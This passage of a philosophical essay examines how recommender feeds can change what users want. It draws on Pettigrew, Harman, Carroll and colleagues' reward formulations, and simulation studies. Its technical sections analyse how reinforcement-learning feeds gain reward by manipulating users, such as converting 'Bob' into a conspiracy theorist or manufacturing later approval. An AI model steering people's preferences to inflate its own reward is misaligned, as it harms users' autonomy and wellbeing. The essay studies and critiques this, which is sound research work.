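The third connection matters most for Mara, and Pettigrew introduces it to solve a problem with equal weights. Suppose a woman values life in her oppressive society at 2, and always has. She can work to reform it, which would lead her to value her life at 4 now and later. Or she can learn to like things as they are, which would lead her to value her life at 9 later. If her past, present and future selves count equally, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, which is more than reform scores. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to bad circumstances, and few would want a theory of choice to recommend acquiring them. Pettigrew suggests giving a later self less weight the further its relevant values are from the present self's.

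If this consideration reduced the weight on the climbing Mara from 0.5 to 0.3, the climbing feed would be worth 5.5, and Mara should keep her present feed even if success were certain.

Pettigrew thinks this rule also deals with extreme later selves. He imagines Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity and knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew says that however intensely the retired Fernando wants this, he will get less weight as his values move away from the present Fernando's, and the two effects will balance out. But that depends on how fast the weight falls. If success is certain, the climbing feed wins whenever *w*, the later self's weight, is greater than 2 ÷ (*v* − 4), where *v* is how much the later self values the feed. If *v* is 9, the threshold is 0.4, but if an unusually effective feed could raise *v* to 24,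 a weight just over 0.1 would be enough. Pettigrew doesn't say how quickly the weight should fall, so his rule doesn't guarantee protection against an influence that makes people like its results intensely.

Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own decisions, and it leaves them a lot of freedom in choosing the weight. If a company chooses *w* for Mara, it can often get the answer it wants by setting *w* above or below the threshold.

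### "You will be glad of it later"

The company might try to avoid these difficulties by pointing out that Mara will be glad. People often reason like this about themselves. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

Expecting to be glad of a choice later can be a terrible reason to make it. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make choices that seriously harmed her, but would keep her happy with those choices and glad she had taken the drug. If she knew this in advance, she would not treat her future gladness as a reason to take it.

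She therefore sets aside cases in which the later gladness is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence, but the problem remains. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she would love the child and reasonably be glad to have had it. But she would also be glad if she waited. The same argument therefore supports both having a baby now and waiting, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

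Harman suggests that such arguments rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if people reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and will not be in a worse position to judge by then, they should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because it makes sense to trust a future self who will know more. But *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) reports that Harman thinks the version for desires is a fallacy. The mother's gladness is reasonable because of her attachment to a particular child. A girl who has no child yet lacks that attachment, and learning more facts would not give it to her.

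Howard applies the argument to decisions that people make for others, which is closer to a platform's position. One of her examples is a story about a circus clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. As an old man, the clown blessed his father for it on French television. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, that wouldn't have justified breaking his legs.

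Howard thinks the father went wrong by considering how his son would feel in only one future. If he had left his son's legs alone, his son might have become a baker and been equally glad that he did. She makes the same criticism of parents who decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant by predicting that the child will be glad of their choice. The argument works just as well for the opposite choice, so it supports neither. Howard disputes Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, but she thinks this point holds even if Harman is right. She concludes that later attitudes can help to justify a decision, but only if the person deciding considers them in all the relevant possible futures.

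A platform could follow this advice better than most parents can. It could give a climbing-heavy feed to one random group of users with Mara's faint interest and a mixed feed to another, then ask both groups a year later how they felt. If 80% of each group were glad, that would be no reason to prefer either feed.

If 90% of the climbing group and 60% of the mixed group were glad, the comparison would be more informative, but it would not show whether the climbing feed suited people better or was better at making them approve of it. Harman's drug would do very well in such a trial. Howard's comparison corrects for looking at only one future, but not for an influence that changes the people who are judging.

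Pettigrew finds a different mistake in the argument from gladness. He takes being glad of a choice to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which a person can do while thinking poorly of both. Suppose that after a year of climbing videos, Mara values the climbing feed at 5 and her old feed at 2. She is glad she switched. If she had kept her old feed, though, she would now value it at 6. The useful comparison is between 5 and 6, but if we ask Mara whether she is glad she switched, she will compare 5 with 2.

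The reverse can happen too. Pettigrew imagines two pills that change people's tastes, each served with a dessert. The first makes people love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with the sorbet. The second makes them hate sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and it comes with the ice cream. The first option is obviously better, even though people who take it will wish they had the ice cream, while people who take the second will be glad they didn't get the sorbet.

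### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended steering people's choices without removing any options, as long as it left people better off "as judged by themselves". This well-known test for public policy depends partly on people's later approval. A feed can steer choices without removing options every time it orders items, since people are more likely to choose whatever comes first in a list.

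Pettigrew gives a demanding version of the test. A nudge passes if people who learn exactly how it was done are happy both with what they chose and with having been influenced that way. Someone who was indifferent to a flu vaccination might well approve of having been nudged into getting one.

He credits Paul and Sunstein with noticing that a nudge can change the preferences people later use to judge it. In his version, a man is firmly against adopting a child, and his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child. When officials reveal what they did, he says he is glad they did it, because otherwise he would never have had the most important thing in his life. The nudge passes the test, and telling him about the methods makes no difference, because he now judges them by what they gave him.

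The economist Robert Sugden has criticised the test for a different reason. Thaler and Sunstein often treat people's choices as mistakes that better attention or self-control would correct, as if settled preferences lay behind them. Sugden argues that when people's choices depend on how options are presented, there may be no settled preferences to recover. An outsider who claims to follow people's own judgment may therefore have chosen which of their judgments to follow. This problem could arise for Mara before a feed has changed her, since her interest in climbing is still vague, whereas the problem Paul and Sunstein raise would arise afterwards.

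One solution could be to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it. A tool that logged Pettigrew out after five minutes would pass, because both at one o'clock and at 1:31 he prefers leaving after five minutes. The climbing feed would fail, because Mara prefers the feed she has now. But this stricter test would also rule out some changes that seem good. Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, for example, would have said no beforehand but was happy afterwards. Pettigrew asks whether there is a better test and leaves the question open.

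Later judgments can still be useful when they are unfavourable. A feed that changes what people care about tends to make them approve of the change, so if many users are unhappy with it even after a year of its influence, that is a serious warning. The warning isn't conclusive, though. Pettigrew describes a novelist, Cheragh, who knows that writing her book will raise her literary standards so much that she will wish she hadn't written it, although it would meet the standards she has now. Mara might similarly look back on a year of climbing videos and find them shallow because they had taught her what good climbing looks like.

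## What would a system do if told to serve one of these selves?

A platform has to choose which of Mara's selves to serve, even if she leaves that question open. The software that ranks her feed needs a quantity to maximise, and that quantity has to reflect the preferences of some version of her. Computer scientists have worked out what a capable system would do under each choice. Most of their results come from simulations or from proofs about small invented worlds, so they show the behaviour a formula rewards, which may differ from what real feeds do.

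### A model in which people change

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The state is the current situation, such as what Mara has watched tonight. An action is something the system can do, such as showing her a climbing video. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function gives each step a number, such as how many minutes she watches. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

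Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies by trial and error. The formula that ranked the gossip clip above the essay scored each video separately. A feed trained by reinforcement learning can also rank a video higher because of what Mara will do after watching it.

A standard Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the person has a "cognitive state", written θ. This state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges events. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule covers θ as well, so an action can change both what happens next and how the person will judge it.

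Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count. More data would not settle this, since the system in their model already has full information about every reward function and how each action would change the person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

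In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his ordinary state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

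Ordinary Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even when he would have stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step as he is at that step. Ordinary Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores each later one at 100. Over *H* steps:

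always showing them = −100 + 100 × (*H* − 1)

never showing them = 10 × *H*

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and showing him the theories scores 0. Over three steps, showing him the theories scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Over ten, the scores are 800 and 100. So the system converts Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective. Such systems add up clicks or similar signals, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

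Even if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist enough to score it −1,000 instead of −100, the system would still convert him once it planned 13 steps ahead. Ordinary Bob could keep lowering his score as the horizon grew, but the conspiracy theorist could keep raising his, so the contest would never end.

Under final reward, Bob's preferences at the end determine the score for the whole sequence, so his original objection doesn't count. The system now converts him even if there is only one step, because one exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist who scores that exposure at 100, whereas ordinary Bob would have scored being left alone at 10. A platform would come close to this objective if it asked users once a year how they felt about their feeds and trained the feeds to make the answers more positive.

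Under initial reward, the system judges everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, so it leaves him alone. But this protects him only because he started out ordinary. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the platform learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest, it would draw him back in against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year might not fix this, because while the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more.

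### Derek the reluctant poet

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score every step of it at −10.

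An assistant that maximised initial reward would get Derek writing and keep him at it. The life he now wants would change his preferences so that he stopped wanting it. His unhappiness would not affect what the assistant did, even if he scored each step at −1,000.

Derek wants to be a poet whether or not he enjoys it, so encouraging him to start seems defensible. Pressing him to continue long after he has come to hate it is much harder to defend.

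An assistant maximizing final reward would encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. He would then give up poetry and regain his old ambition, so he would judge his time as a poet by the preferences of someone who admires that life. An assistant maximizing real-time reward would leave him alone, because his unhappiness would count while he felt it. Real-time reward therefore leads to a good outcome for Derek and a bad one for Bob, while initial reward does the opposite if Bob starts out ordinary.

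### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R(θ, t) is the score the person would give step t if they were in cognitive state θ. Their state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Σ means the sum over all steps, and "inaction" means a policy of doing nothing. The system maximises the expected value of the formula, except in the last row, which gives conditions a policy must meet.

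| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards creating selves that give high scores |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | If changes in preferences don't count, the system has no reason to cause them | Locks people in, and can make them miserable |
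| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(θₜ′, t), where θₜ′ is the person's state at step t under inaction | People change anyway, and the system should keep up | Cannot aim for better preferences than people would have developed anyway, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Rules out influence, then serves each moment | Often permits little except inaction |
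| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change people | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | One self, perhaps a fully informed one, is the right judge | Someone must choose θ*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Σ R(θ, t) is at least as high as under inaction for every θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | No possible self should lose because the system exists | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

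Pettigrew's weighted average of selves is not among the eight. A simple version would score the whole sequence twice, once as each Bob would, and take the weighted average of the two totals. It would convert Bob whenever the conspiracy theorist's weight exceeded about 35%, so equal weights would not prevent the conversion.

Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to act against what every self prefers. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. In both states they would rather the system left them alone. Over five steps, leaving them alone earns 25 points, while influencing them four times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The second total is higher because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. This again puts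 two selves on one scale, though nobody has shown that the influenced person's 20 represents more satisfaction than the original person's 5.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the right formula is in the table or that someone will think of it. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she does, even for the times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these scores and transitions can do both. A feed full of climbing could resemble either case, and we could not tell which from Mara's scores alone.

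### Giving every self a veto

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, extends the idea that a person should approve of a change both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the system could produce would find it at least as good as inaction. From these policies, ParetoUD selects those that cannot be improved for one self without becoming worse for another.

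The requirement that both selves agree is strict. Ordinary Bob thinks any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than none, so he vetoes it. The conspiracy theorist would much prefer to see them, but the system does nothing without ordinary Bob's agreement. It does nothing in Derek's case either, because of the unhappy poet's veto.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule will usually recommend it. This slightly overstates the problem, because the rule discards inaction if another policy is better for some selves and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A system could persuade Taylor to do either. The cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them and the present Taylor think staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage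 either career, but doesn't determine which.

Such agreement may be rare on a feed. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves can veto its actions, including selves that nobody would want to become. If the selves veto every action, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. But doing nothing would mean showing Mara a blank feed when she opened the app to watch something.

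### Looking further ahead, or less far

Limiting how far ahead the system plans could also protect Bob, since a system that maximises real-time reward leaves him alone when it plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons are dangerous in a fairly broad class of cases. Suppose a system can change someone's preferences once, irreversibly, in a world where nothing happens by chance. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change as long as it plans far enough ahead. This is because a small gain at every step eventually outweighs even a huge one-off loss.

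Short horizons have a different problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets a high score immediately and only later makes people trust the feed less. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and its tests supported the idea. In their own version of the problem, a system that looks further ahead shows ordinary news until the last step of its plan and then switches to clickbait.

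No planning horizon removes the incentive for every kind of influence. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each later step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A platform that lengthened its horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore give its system an incentive to cultivate addictive habits, which take longer to form.

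It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It picked one video at a time, but that prediction included the watch time its later choices would add. Carroll and colleagues show that if a platform keeps retraining such a system on its latest results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the policy that long-term planning would have found. They caution that accurate predictions are hard to make and that real platforms keep changing, so nobody knows how close actual feeds come to this.

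### How tastes might drift

Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist in a single step, but other researchers have modelled gradual change. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for an item depends on the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each item,

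new tastes = old tastes + η × affinity × item,

where η controls how fast tastes change, and the new arrow is then rescaled to length 1. People therefore move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

Suppose Mara has an affinity of 0.1 for climbing videos, η is 0.1, and the feed shows her only identical climbing videos. Her affinity will reach 0.70 after 24 videos and 0.99 after 48. If it started at −0.1, a mild dislike, it would reach −0.70 and −0.99 instead.

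Getting high ratings is very easy in this model. The system only has to find one item that Mara likes slightly and repeat it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the system's total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If real tastes worked like this, high ratings would be poor evidence that a feed had found what Mara already wanted. The researchers therefore take on the harder task of keeping a person's tastes roughly unchanged. They prove that a suitable mix of items can do this if the catalogue is varied enough. However, their model leaves out boredom, and Mara might tire of climbing videos well before the 48th.

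A recommender can change people's tastes even if its designers assume that tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a system that makes this assumption while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. The system has to balance recommending the items that seem best so far against trying others to learn more. In this model, favouring the apparent best items more heavily can polarise users' tastes, though under some conditions the system still learns what users like.

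These results depend on what the researchers assume about people. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, consuming an item changes someone's tastes whether or not they like the item. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that a recommendation directly changes the opinions of people who click on it, while those who don't click can still be influenced by other people. Mara's twelve-second pause would change her in the first model but might not in the second.

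*MTRec* (2025) infers a hidden "mental reward" from users' behaviour and treats preference shifts as one source of randomness in it. This might improve predictions, but it does not reveal whether the feed or Mara's friends caused a shift. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how a system could infer what people like while they are still finding out themselves, for example which films they enjoy. That would help if Mara has a preference she has not discovered, but less if she has yet to form one, because the method assumes that there are true preferences to infer.

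### Putting a price on change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that platforms forecast how a new feed would change people before releasing it. A platform already has records of what it showed users and what they chose. The researchers train a model on such records to estimate each user's current preferences and use those to predict the user's next choice. They then run the model with the new feed. The feed offers a list, the model simulates a choice and updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and the process repeats.

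The platform must also decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" they are fairly willing to trust and flag anything that departs far from them, without trying to define good changes. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. They approximate it with a feed of random items.

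The size of a departure is the difference between how much a user values the chosen items and how much the same user would have valued them after a safe shift. If the climbing feed has led Mara to value its videos at 9, and she would have valued them at 4 without it, the departure is 5.

Their penalised system adds three scores, weighted equally in the experiments: the value of what the user chooses according to their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under the baseline. Suppose Mara's preferences would not have changed under the baseline. Once climbing takes hold, the climbing feed scores 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 and her present feed scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the system keeps her present feed. Her current preferences alone would have favoured the climbing feed by 9 to 6. But the penalty only discourages changing people's preferences and does not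 rule it out. If the climbing feed could raise Mara's later value from 9 to 11, it would win by 19 to 18.

The researchers tested their method on simulated users, each of whom made ten choices. The table shows the average total value of those choices by each standard:

| Feed | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
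| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the most engagement by shifting users towards one kind of taste. The content they ended up choosing had no value by the standard of their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but the penalized system got less engagement than the simple one that looked one step ahead, and a company might be reluctant to accept that.

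These scores relied on the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform can observe. When the researchers used their trained model instead, it ranked the penalised and unpenalised feeds in the same order, but it overestimated the manipulative feed's value by initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that changing people would improve a feed's results, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work when manipulation improves a feed's results, but it provides no evidence about how often that is true of real feeds.

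The baseline is a problem for both papers. A year of random videos, a year of posts in order of publication and a year without the app could each leave Mara with different preferences, and it isn't obvious which counts as leaving her alone. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline also isn't necessarily good for her, since without the feed's influence she might have kept watching gossip and wishing she didn't.

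### Evidence from real platforms

Researchers can create one kind of inaction baseline by paying people to leave a platform or otherwise cutting off their access. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. Those who left followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. This is evidence that using a platform changes people, and it is much stronger than evidence from a simulation. But the experiment removed friends' posts, groups and advertisements along with the ranking algorithm, so it cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

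An earlier experiment on 689,003 Facebook users isolated the effect of what people saw in their feeds. Altering the mix of posts changed the emotions that users expressed in their own posts. The experiment did not show whether users' lasting preferences, such as an interest in climbing, also changed.

A 2014 study of film recommendations, cited by Lankireddy and colleagues, is closer to Mara's case. Users received a narrower range of recommendations over time, much as models of drifting taste predict, but those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. Like the new climbers' gladness, their satisfaction does not show whether the recommendations suited their tastes or had narrowed those tastes.

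Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. In 2024 they still considered it an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change what people want, and want to govern how they do it. They point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often for good reasons. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system would try to improve a person's wellbeing as best it could estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. They call these limits meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how one's preferences may change, and propose five:

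- The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied, looking back, with what happened.
- The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape preferences.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

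Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and ran no experiments. It separates beliefs from preferences, which Carroll and colleagues combine in θ, and this may be its most useful feature. That separation could distinguish Bob from Diana. If the conspiracy theories are false, a feed that makes Bob believe them breaks the limit on factual error, whereas a trainer can nudge Diana without deceiving her. The separation helps less with Mara, who could come to love climbing or gossip without believing anything false.

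The limit on dissatisfaction uses the person's preferences at the end of the period. It would catch ordinary regret, such as Mara's over a year of gossip clips. But Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets, and someone who had taken Harman's drug would have none either. The problem of produced endorsement therefore returns, though in a milder form than under final reward. A system that maximises final reward gains from every additional point of approval, while Kanwal and Tran's needs only enough to stay within the limit. It could still do that by changing Mara until she no longer regrets what it showed her. It could also stay within the limit on conflict by making her lose her wish to read more.

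Much therefore depends on how strictly the system limits influence. If the limit is tight, Mara at the end of the year will be close to the person she would have been under the baseline, so the feed can't have manufactured much of her approval. If it is loose, the feed may have manufactured most of it. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at each time as

Δ(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline.

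Kanwal and Tran cap both the sum of these distances and each distance separately. They describe the cap on each distance as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person has moved in total. In the earlier model of drifting, each evening of videos raised the value of Mara's climbing Saturday by 0.1. A speed limit of 0.2 an evening would allow this drift to continue indefinitely. Their formula, with the same cap of 0.2 and a baseline in which she stays as she is, would stop it on the third evening, when the distance reached 0.3. The formula seems better at catching slow drift, but it would also block slow changes that are good for her.

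Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss some large effects. If a feed had an equal chance of making Mara love climbing or hate it, the average of her possible preferences might hardly change, even though she was certain to. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran leave others to decide how large the limits should be, how to measure distance and which baseline to use. They accept that a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone with an addiction, because it would protect the addiction, and suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline. A year of climbing videos might be a large departure from what Mara would have become without the app, but a small one from what she would have become with a good climbing instructor. Someone would have to decide which comparison was right for her before the formula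 could limit anything.

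## Can a feed help people find out what they value?

Strict limits on how much a feed may change people would also rule out some changes they are grateful for. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix was recommending more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown uses her story to argue that recommender systems, despite their faults, can help people understand themselves.

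### Hao, House and Farah

Brown points out that people learn who they are from others as well as from introspection. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. A feed can add to what friends and relatives notice, because people do things online that they have never told anyone about. A feed also depends on the behaviour of similar users, so it may help people see whom they resemble.

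Brown's next case is invented. Hao, who is in his mid-forties, has been with his wife since his early twenties. He has always known that he is bisexual, but it has never played much part in his life. He notices that much of his feed is meant for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like one of them, and begins to want to explore that side of himself. The feed drew Hao's and House's attention to certain items without giving advice, and they reached their own conclusions. House seems to have discovered something that was already true of her, while Hao formed a new wish about how to live.

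Farah, also invented, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as progressive. She notices a lot of posts for conservative Muslim women in her feed and is annoyed to think that she still behaves like one, so she spends more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives. But she may be getting the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. In that case she is trying to get rid of a trait she doesn't have, and may have distanced herself from her family for nothing.

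Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood where many LGBTQ+ people live. Brown replies that Hao could still work out what being bisexual means to him, whatever the reason for the posts. That is fair, but it weakens the case for feeds as a source of self-knowledge. If posts Hao saw because of his address can help him as much as posts that reflect his behaviour, the benefit comes mainly from his own thinking, and a novel might have prompted the same thoughts. A feed has an advantage only if it raises such questions more often for the people they apply to, and one true story and two invented ones can't show whether it does.

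Brown's remedy for Farah's mistake is to have recommenders explain their recommendations. "Users like you watched this" would not have helped her, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her postcode. Brown compares this with advising a partner to take a new job. If he says only "you should", she has little basis for deciding. If he says she would make a great manager, or that she would halve her commute, she can judge for herself how much that reason matters.

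Good explanations are hard to produce, however. In 2018 Black users of Netflix reported that it seemed to be choosing films for them by race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. The system had found patterns in viewing, and nobody outside the company could tell which. A model may group people by something with no social meaning, such as having recently bought a novelty sweater. If a platform described such a group as "people who like climbing", Mara would easily understand the explanation, but it might not be the real reason for what she saw.

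### Taking an algorithm's word for it

The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with letting a machine answer questions about one's own mind. According to Brown, one example in *Listening to algorithms* (2024) is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that predicted its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to say, based on the band's prediction, that they were angry.

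Doyle would object to the band even if it were accurate. Like insurers, such systems infer what a person is probably like from what people who share a certain property tend to be like. Doyle compares this with using predictive algorithms in criminal law, where critics object to "guilt by membership in a reference class". In both cases people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions. Doyle explains this feeling with agentialism, the view that people have special authority about their own minds because it is up to them to make up their minds, not because they have better evidence than anyone else. On this view, someone who asks an algorithm what she wants is leaving it a decision that only she can make.

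Brown first replies that Hao and House did not defer to anything. Their feeds led them to ask questions, such as "Could I be bisexual?", that no recommender could answer for them. Doyle's objection applies only to people who take an algorithm's verdict at face value, not to those who weigh it with their other evidence. Brown also replies that consulting the experience of similar people can be a rational way to make big decisions, as Pettigrew argues about parenthood.

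The first reply succeeds. The second is weaker, because Pettigrew's survey helps someone predict how much they would enjoy a life, whereas Doyle is concerned with what people believe, want and intend. House's case also favours Brown more than most cases would. People do not usually decide their sexual orientation, so she could reasonably treat her viewing habits as evidence of it. But whether Mara will commit to climbing is partly her decision, and she can't settle it just by learning that people like her usually do.

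The line between asking and answering is also less clear on a feed than in conversation. A friend might ask Mara whether she has ever thought of climbing, but a feed that shows her climbing posts every night for six months does more than ask, even if it never tells her she is a climber. *Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* makes the related criticism that digital platforms create knowledge about people, as some older media did, but leave out self-reflection. People have to think about themselves to keep a diary, whereas a platform can build a detailed profile of Mara without her doing so. She can still reflect on what it shows her, as House did, but nothing in an ordinary feed requires her to.

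### People who see themselves in TikTok

Many people think their feeds are about them. For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in California about TikTok between February and May 2021. Thirteen attended community colleges and eleven a private university. Eighteen were women, the average age was 23, and all took part for course credit.

Most of the students believed TikTok's algorithm had learned who they were from what they watched. One said it showed her "everything from the corners of my mind". They valued a feed that covered many of their interests and kept up as those interests changed. One woman was sick of Instagram's Explore page because it was still full of Disney, which she had loved when she was 16. But people did not want the system to forget everything. The same woman was pleased that videos about frogs kept coming back after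 long gaps.

A few students were uncomfortable because their feeds catered to interests they thought were unhealthy, such as snack foods. They thought the algorithm had correctly detected something about them that they would rather not have been reminded of. Other students tried to train their feeds. One white student noticed that most of the people in her feed were white, so she began deliberately liking videos by Black creators.

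Lee and colleagues call this strategic refinement, and distinguish it from organic refinement, in which people watch what they enjoy. They point out that the two can look the same, since both consist of likes, pauses and replays. This makes behaviour harder to interpret. If Mara watches a video essay to the end because she wants her feed to make her a reader, she is acting on an ideal preference, but the platform may record the view as evidence of what she already enjoys.

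Interviews like these show how people understand their feeds, but not whether they are right. The researchers did not compare anyone's feed with an independent measure of their interests, and they could not tell whether an interest came before the videos. If a feed had shown someone frogs until she loved them, she too would say that it reflected her well. All the students were active users, so the sample left out people who had found that TikTok reflected them poorly and stopped using it. The researchers also asked the students to describe the algorithm as if it were a person, which may partly explain why many of them talked about it as one. The sample included few LGBTQ+ people, who feature in two of Brown's three cases. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which LGBTQ+ users found that TikTok sometimes affirmed their identities and sometimes violated them.

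More recent work suggests that a mirror may be the wrong comparison. In *Networked Communities and the Algorithmic Other*, Steeves (2025) revisits earlier data on young people's experiences of social media. She argues that they treat algorithms as another participant in social life and examine their own performances from the algorithm's point of view. People behave differently when they think someone is watching, so Mara might sit through a climbing video partly because she likes being someone whose feed has climbing in it. Her feed would then partly reflect the image she was trying to present.

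### Showing things to find out

A feed based only on past behaviour can't easily find interests a person has never had a chance to show. Engineers deal with this through exploration, which means showing items partly to learn from the person's response. The alternative, showing whatever currently has the highest predicted value, is called exploitation.

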